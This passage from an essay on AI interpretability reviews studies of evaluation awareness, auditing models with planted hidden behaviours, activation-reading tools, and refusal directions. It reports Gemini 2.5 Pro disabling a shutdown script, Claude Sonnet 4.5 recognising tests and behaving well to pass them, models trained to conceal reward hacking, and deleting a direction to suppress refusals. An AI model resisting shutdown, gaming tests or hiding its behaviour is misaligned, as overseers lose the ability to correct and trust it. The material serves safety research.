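Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these figures by examining descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and counting the response if any description referred to a test. Checking so many positions makes false alarms more likely, as with the salmon's voxels. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by accident, about 5 per cent of responses would be counted by chance. The low rate in real conversations is therefore an important control. Two of 50 real coding sessions at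 Anthropic met the criterion, and in both people were designing evaluations, so the descriptions reflected the topic of the conversation rather than a suspicion on Claude's part.

The team also rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to Claude's activations, and fell when they subtracted that direction. So the descriptions do track something that differs between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way. None of the three experiments shows that the descriptions track a belief.

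The claims in a description therefore differ in how well anyone can check them:

| Claim | Available check |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions a white jacket | Read the prompt |
| The model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" | Change the activation and see which rhyme follows |
| Some internal state differs between tests and real use | Compare tests, realistic rewrites and real conversations |
| The model believes it is being tested | Only indirect evidence from its behaviour |

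Researchers could gather more of that indirect evidence. A model's belief that it is being tested should affect many kinds of decisions, so reducing that belief should make the model act as it does when it has good reason to think a situation is real. But researchers have no independent record of what the model believed, whereas Johansson's team had a record of which face each person chose. Anthropic acknowledges that claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to verify than claims about the text.

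The absence of suspicion in the descriptions is even weaker evidence. In the blackmail test, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly attribute this to sampling only 50 positions in a long response. But the descriptions didn't mention suspicion even at the words right next to where Claude expressed it.

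## Do explanations help anyone predict, diagnose or change a network?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a model's activations in words, and they often get details wrong. They may still be useful if people who read the descriptions do a task better than people who don't. Researchers have tested NLAs and other tools this way, mostly with AI agents instead of people doing the task, and the results range from large gains to none.

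### A fault traced to its training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions for one such conversation, they found references to Russian before anything in the prompt could explain them. The user mentioned vodka only later, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then checked five conversations, each answered in a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

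This made the team suspect a fault in the training data. If somebody had translated non-English prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model trained on them would learn to guess the user's "real" language from slight cues. The team later found training examples like this.

They didn't need to trust the descriptions, because they could check the idea against the training data. They may not have needed the descriptions at all. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described the fault to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the right cause first nine times. Opus 4.5 listed it first three times and among its first three guesses six times. Karvonen and colleagues knew the cause when they described the fault, which may have made it easier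 to guess. Still, an engineer with a chatbot might well have thought of the faulty data without an NLA.

We can only judge a tool by comparing it with what the same person or agent would have achieved without it. The difference is the tool's *uplift*:

uplift = score with the tool − score without the tool

An agent that finds 60 per cent of faults with a tool has gained a lot if it would find only 20 per cent without the tool, but nothing if it would still find 60 per cent. The agent without the tool should have everything else, such as the full transcript of the conversation or the chance to question the model, because much of what a tool finds in the activations is also in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked the progress of their NLAs on five tests, and note that a language model that read the full input would probably score highly on all of them.

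### Would this edit change the answer?

Karvonen and colleagues measured uplift on naturally occurring faults. One involves the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9. When the parameters were called "a" and "b" instead, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names evidently caused the error, and someone who understood this should be able to predict that renaming the parameters would mostly prevent it.

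Their system, CHIVE, finds and investigates such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 per cent of the time. It then runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how many show the behaviour. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support Opus's explanation.

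These explanations may still be partly wrong, so the test relies only on the measured results. Each test item claims that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The team labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. With 30 responses per rate, the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be noise. The false claims are fairly hard to spot, because Opus had selected each of those edits as worth testing. The team also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not recur. For Gemma, these removals and balancing the number of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

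An agent then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query Gemma's activations up to five times with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature, an NLA, or an *activation oracle*, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. The team didn't allow interventions, because an agent that could edit the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

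The scores below give the probability that the agent ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools also did not help when the team studied a second model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or when the team kept all 4,433 claims about Gemma. Allowing more queries or showing more positions made almost no difference. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

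### Why the tools did not help

The agents did use the tools' output, but it sometimes led them to wrong predictions. In one case, a user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Replacing that default stopped the behaviour, so Gemma had copied the name from there. The agent predicted this correctly when it had only the transcript. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. With those descriptions, the agent concluded that Gemma had produced the name from its own knowledge, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

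In another case the descriptions helped. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The transcript-only agent thought the surrounding code had prompted this mistake. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the trick but nothing specific to the surrounding code, so the agent with the NLA correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake if the surrounding code were removed.

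The NLA made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would change nothing. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that did change something and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that didn't, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript. The agent needed evidence of whether one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims about edits that mattered and found that the descriptions the agent had read stated the causal link for only three. Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by only 0.001. On Woodward's account, an explanation must include information about how the outcome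 would differ if its causes were different, which the descriptions almost never supplied.

Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it. If activations lack it, researchers may need tools that examine the weights or trace circuits, which this experiment did not test. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because the results of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

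The test also differs from how developers use these tools. They don't need an NLA to find out what a prompt edit does, because CHIVE can run a whole investigation for a dollar or two. They use NLAs for questions they can't answer with a clean experiment, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues accept that sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations than a coding mistake. But they think failure on simple, checkable cases is a discouraging sign for the harder ones.

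### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments proved more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small and a large Qwen model to answer "yes" or "no" to claims about their own behaviour, using roughly 40,000 claims for each model. After training, both models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's transcript-only score on claims from new investigations.

They also improved on a task they had not trained for. A user describes a personal dispute, gives an opinion on who was in the wrong, and asks the model to judge. The model then has to say whether its verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. In half of the test cases it would have been. Before training, the small model always answered yes and was therefore right half the time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where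 it hadn't, which makes it right about 86 per cent of the time:

(82 + 91) ÷ 2 = 86.5

For hints planted in exam questions, the same calculation gives only 65 per cent. The large model reported being influenced far too rarely. Even after training, it identified only 11 per cent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict.

Another model could learn the same thing. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about the small Qwen model, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models had probably learned general patterns in how the target behaves instead of gaining access to their own internal states.

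Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do, but they misled strong models because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Most of the evidence that interpretability tools help comes from *auditing games*. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. The researchers can check the investigator's answer because they know which behaviour they trained, whereas they rarely know the right answer for natural behaviours.

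In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 behaviours such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in four models, training two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained one model in each pair not to confess with a weaker method, and the other with a stronger one. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

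The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the target model. In this tool, a second language model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the investigator had to write these openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never tried to write any.

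Tools that read or changed the models' activations helped only with the easiest targets. For models trained on documents and only weakly trained against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference for weakly trained models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3 or 4 percentage points for models trained more strongly against confessing. One of these tools, which was supposed to steer the models towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

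A tool can also provide good evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools, so low scores here do not prove that the tools found nothing.

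Clues from a sparse autoencoder sometimes helped. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without tools and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with automatically written openings, so finding it did not require access to the model's activations.

### Auditing with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a better result for internal tools in their auditing experiment. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reasons. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew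 it was exploiting errors in reward models.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data managed this in 12 per cent of runs. That rate is low, but auditors with only conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never succeeded. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected chocolate with the model's other habits.

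The gain from the NLA depended on which data the auditor could search. When it could search the pretraining documents, it usually typed in "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, so the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the later stages of training, where the study did not appear, so the NLA helped. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the connection between them.

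### When a model can explain itself

An auditor may be able to learn as much by asking the model as by looking inside it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance whether each model would give a true explanation. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. A rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decisions, a third learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant fields, and a third had no training in giving reasons.

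An agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. In some runs it also saw the model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Extra information | Models with no training in explaining | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
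| Model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation was the best method. Otherwise, the best method was *relevance patching*, which refines the gradient to estimate how much each field contributes to the decision. Plain gradients also helped, but less. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

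The successful tools measured something different from the others. Zhong and colleagues examined why each tool's scores varied between fields. For relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation, beyond what the field's name and value explained. The *logit lens* translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would favour as output. For this tool, the same figure was 2 per cent, while the field's identity accounted for 47 per cent. The logit lens showed which field the model represented, but not whether the model used it.

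Even the 4 to 6 points gained by relevance patching are partly due to a weak comparison. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that doesn't look inside the model but takes a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent on the three groups. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. But on the models that give false explanations, it almost equalled relevance patching, so the agent could have made much of that gain by using the examples it already had better.

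Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. For an ideal predictor,

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond what the examples and the model's explanation already provide. If I is 0.02, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If I is 0, the tool can't help, however accurate it is. An ideal predictor would never do worse with more information, but real agents can, as Gemini's scores with the NLA show.

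### A trace left by narrow training

The largest gain comes from an experiment that compares a model before and after it learns a behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets. They ran each model and its original version on the opening words of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations:

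δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

They then translated δ into words, and added a multiple of it to the trained model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When they added δ and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

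An agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not see the results did so for 39 per cent. The first agent also worked out many of the details for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the second.

Minder and colleagues present this more as a warning about planted behaviours than as a success for interpretability. All the training examples shared a subject, so a model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, even when reading unrelated text. This looks like overfitting. When the team removed the δ direction, the models got worse at predicting their special training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. When the team mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the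 training data, no agent reliably identified even the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Planted behaviours can make tools look better than they are. If a model has been taught to hide a secret word, an auditor can search its activations for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. That search doesn't work for a natural fault like Gemma's mistake about randomNum, because the cause is in the prompt with everything else.

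But planted behaviours can also put tools at a disadvantage. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to have a feature for a fictional Oxford study. And models trained not to disclose their planted behaviours, as in AuditBench, may be harder to audit than natural models, which haven't been trained to hide anything. Nobody knows which planted behaviours most resemble the problems future models will have, so researchers should test each tool on several kinds, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend.

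### From finding a fault to correcting it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a network stores a fact helps someone choose where to change it. They used activation patching to find the layers that seemed to matter most for a fact, then edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact. The patching results gave almost no guidance on which layer was best to edit.

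An interpretability tool can also do worse than a simpler method that uses the same activations. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts than linear probes did, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a model's mistakes as it ran. They gave 400 medical messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 described a hazard that needed action. The model flagged 65 of these and missed 79. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages almost perfectly, scoring 0.982 where guessing would score 0.5.

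The most successful correction added a large multiple of the average difference between the model's activations on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 successes. Setting 20 hazard-related sparse autoencoder features to the values they had in successful cases changed nothing. In a different model, designed to pass its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts, suppressing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but spoiled 25 of 47 successes. Suppressing random concepts had a similar effect.

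Basu and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" far more than it acts on, and put the gap at 53 percentage points. That figure is hard to accept because they subtracted the share of hazards the model flagged from the probe's ranking score, which is a different kind of measure. The program that read the model's answers also missed many warnings, and a better version raised the measured share from 45 to 73 per cent.

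The probe's score may be inflated too. One doctor wrote half of the messages for the study, and the other half came from real patients. The doctor's messages contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that could only tell which half a message came from would therefore already score about 0.83:

(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

The sparse autoencoder wasn't a strong example of its kind either. The team trained it on only about 63,000 activations, and it used an average of 1,455 features at a time, which is not very sparse. Changing random features also had no effect, so the edits may have been too small to matter.

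The experiment still shows that a property can be easy to read from a network's activations and hard to use for correcting its output. We would expect this if a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe instead to flag cases for human review when its prediction differs from the model's. The diagnosis of language switching suggests another kind of repair, because developers who find faulty training data can remove it rather than correct the model's activations each time it runs.

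### What kind of information was missing?

These results may seem to conflict because the investigators needed to find out different things. Tools that describe the contents of activations helped when those contents answered the investigator's question and were hard to get elsewhere. The NLA revealed that a model had information about reward-model errors, and the activation differences revealed what subject a model had been trained on. These tools did not help when the investigator could already see all the possible causes and had to work out which ones affected the output. Relevance patching did help with that, because it estimates how the output depends on each part of the input. This pattern fits the experiments so far, but it is only a hypothesis because they differ in many other ways.

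Karvonen and colleagues suggest caution about how developers use NLAs in their reports on new models. They give the example of a claim that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Although this sounds like a description of the model's state, it is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it regarded getting around them as wrong, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They also note that most of these reports don't compare the tool with a careful reading of the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tool added.

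## How faithful must an explanation be for the use made of it?

An engineer who suspects a fault in a model's training data needs only a rough explanation of what the model is doing, because the engineer can check it against the data. An auditor who has to decide whether the model is hiding something has no such check and may need a much more faithful explanation. Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have argued openly about how faithful an explanation the field should aim for.

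### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda and colleagues set out one side in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts with a goal that would help make future AI systems safe, then picks a *proxy task*, which is a measurable task on a current model that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to stop models acting differently when they suspect they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought. It aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that would validate the results.

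The change came partly from experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but could not tell what a somewhat smaller error meant. It learned more from tests like the one in which sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful prompts. Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives can try to identify the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the deception.

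Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), want the whole field to adopt a similar standard. They call work actionable if it leads people to make decisions, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have made. They grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. A claim that the work "could inform safety research" scores low on both. They don't expect every paper to be useful immediately, and they credit early work on circuits with helping to make later applications possible.

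The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as detecting discrimination, and that they can often achieve those ends in other ways. For example, an auditor can compare a lending model's decisions for two groups to find out whether it treats them differently, without knowing how it makes those decisions.

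Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that full reverse-engineering is possible. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare networks to weather systems, which meteorologists do not study molecule by molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, the model would not need to be so large. The explanation mostly leaves out unusual cases, where safety problems tend to arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach that Hendrycks helped develop.

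This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but like Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons, it is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. The verdict that the returns from interpretability are "roughly nonexistent" is hard to reconcile with the auditing experiments in which internal tools helped. The point about unusual cases counts against any rough account, including those that pragmatists rely on.

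### The ambitious reply

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. The author compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the resulting picture may mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. The author also argues that understanding would help with future models, which may differ greatly from current ones. People who fix software by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again, but someone who knows why a safety method works has some idea of which changes would break it.

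The author thinks researchers can also measure progress in ambitious work. In 2022, researchers found a circuit that works out which of two people receives something. It contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also uses a stricter test, which sets everything outside the circuit to its average value over all the training text instead of over prompts for that one task. However, the team gets these circuits by training new, more interpretable models, so the circuits don't yet explain the models people use. On the strictest measures the author knows of, every existing method scores zero.

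One commenter on the essay objects that researchers cannot completely answer even a single question, because they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter adds that if the ambitious side settles for strong but incomplete evidence, how it differs from the pragmatic side is no longer clear.

The two camps are closer than their names suggest. Nanda and colleagues welcome complex methods that have been shown to help with a task, and accept that some researchers should pursue basic science out of curiosity. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, Nanda hopes that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be enough, if other safety techniques cover what is missed. The camps still disagree about whether a more faithful circuit counts as progress before anyone has used it.

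Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), fears that the pragmatic approach will produce neither understanding nor safety. Studying a model's internals takes more work, but researchers who do it have to compete on the chosen task with simpler methods. Projects then survive if they improve the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't show the model's mechanism and can describe thoughts that the model never had. The worry about incentives seems right, but the example is less clear-cut, because those descriptions did help auditors who could not search the relevant training data.

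### Two cases where a rough account was enough

Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a command-line environment when it learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It could disable the script responsible, and sometimes did so even when asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown.

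This could have been a sign of a self-preservation drive. The team read the chain of thought, which suggested that Gemini was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

Nobody had looked inside the network, and the explanation doesn't describe how Gemini weighs two instructions. The team didn't need that knowledge to find out whether the conflict caused the behaviour in this setting, because they could test it by removing the conflict. The result doesn't show that Gemini would accept shutdown in a setting where something else might cause it to resist.

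The team's other example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

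Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough, which is true if the aim was to find out whether the 0 per cent could be trusted. It would not be enough to estimate how often Claude misbehaves in real use. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so the real rate might be higher. But changing a model's activations can also cause side effects, which might account for some of the 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling these out as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

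### When the inputs change

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components involved in one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance, so other parts of the network must also have been involved.

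*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A model translates sentences about doctors into Spanish, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine "el". If all the doctors in the sentences the researchers examine are men, and all the men are doctors, then "the neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" fit equally well. Only the first would mean that the model assumes doctors are male. To tell which is right, the researchers would need a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

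An explanation can therefore succeed on a proxy task and fail in use, even if nobody made a mistake. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, bases its reply to the pragmatists on this point. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail in those situations. Nanda and colleagues largely accept this danger. Their example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. They sensibly recommend regularly testing a method on different data, but the researcher still has to think of data on which it would fail. A more faithful account of what the detector responds to would help the researcher choose that data.

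### When nothing turns up

The riskiest use of a rough account is probably to conclude that a model is safe because a tool found nothing. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested this with a game in which language models had reason to lie. Sparse autoencoder features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most examples where the model was plainly lying. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions activated reliably. An auditor who watched just the deception features would have concluded that the model was honest.

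*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the underlying logic precisely. Let φ(s) be the model's internal state in situation s, and p the tool that reads it. Then

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

If a tool gives different readings in two situations, the model's states must differ, but different states can also give the same reading. In the absolute-value network, for example, the two hidden activations are (0, 3) for x = −3 and (3, 0) for x = 3. A tool that reads only their sum gives 3 both times, so its reading doesn't show the sign of x, even though the activations do. Identical readings show that the states are identical only if the tool preserves all the information in the state it reads.

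Practical tools nearly always lose something, so silence is at best a matter of probability. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is lying, and has a detector that goes off for 60 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of honest statements. If it stays silent, the chance of a lie falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5 per cent

If the detector catches only 10 per cent of lies, the same calculation gives about 9.5 per cent, so the auditor learns almost nothing when it flags no lies. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the detector catches lies in models that are known to lie. That figure may still not apply to untested kinds of deception.

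### A ladder of claims

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly what kind of claim they are making. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with three levels:

- *Association*: does A tend to occur with B?
- *Intervention*: does changing A change B?
- *Counterfactual*: in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. Probes and written labels for features provide evidence of association, and ablation and activation patching provide evidence from intervention. Researchers who write that a model "encodes" a concept, or that they have found "the circuit" for a task, can easily seem to claim more than such evidence establishes.

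In a pilot study of how common such wording is, Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by type of evidence and strength of wording. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5 per cent had wording that could be read as stronger than the evidence. The figure fell to 47.0 per cent when the team didn't count cases that rested only on conventional phrases. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Different models' ratings of the wording's strength agreed only moderately, and the study doesn't show that the papers' findings were wrong. But a regulator who reads only the abstract may well take "the circuit" literally.

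The hierarchy doesn't tell researchers what to test next. Hu and colleagues offer six principles for that, which researchers can revisit in any order:

- Check how far a result depends on the way it was measured.
- Treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, since the behaviour may be organised at another level.
- Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
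- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Find out how the parts depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across inputs, training runs and models, and revise the explanation accordingly.

### "This feature makes the model refuse"

Refusal of harmful requests is a good test case because chatbots are trained to do it and researchers have studied it for several years. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active when a model refuses and inactive when it answers. This association supports the claim that the feature predicts refusal on similar prompts. But the feature might be responding to violent words, which are common in prompts that the model refuses. Lee and colleagues also cite a case in which a refusal feature found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

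The next step is to intervene. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's activations suppressed its refusals of harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Nanda and colleagues regard this as a good example of a mechanistic claim with a testable prediction. The result justifies saying that changing this direction changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not calling it *the* refusal direction, because other directions might have the same effect.

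Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some prompts were dangerous, some were incomplete, and some asked for something a language model can't do. Each set gave its own direction, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 to the others. Yet adding almost any of these directions strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts and 93 per cent of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. One made the model stress that it isn't human, and another made it say that it didn't understand.

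Adding a direction therefore couldn't show which one the model normally uses. Removing directions was more informative. When the team removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined many of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 sets prevented more refusals of harmful prompts than removing any single one did. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of features, while other features are specific to particular kinds of refusal. They tested only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and don't claim that the same holds for much larger ones.

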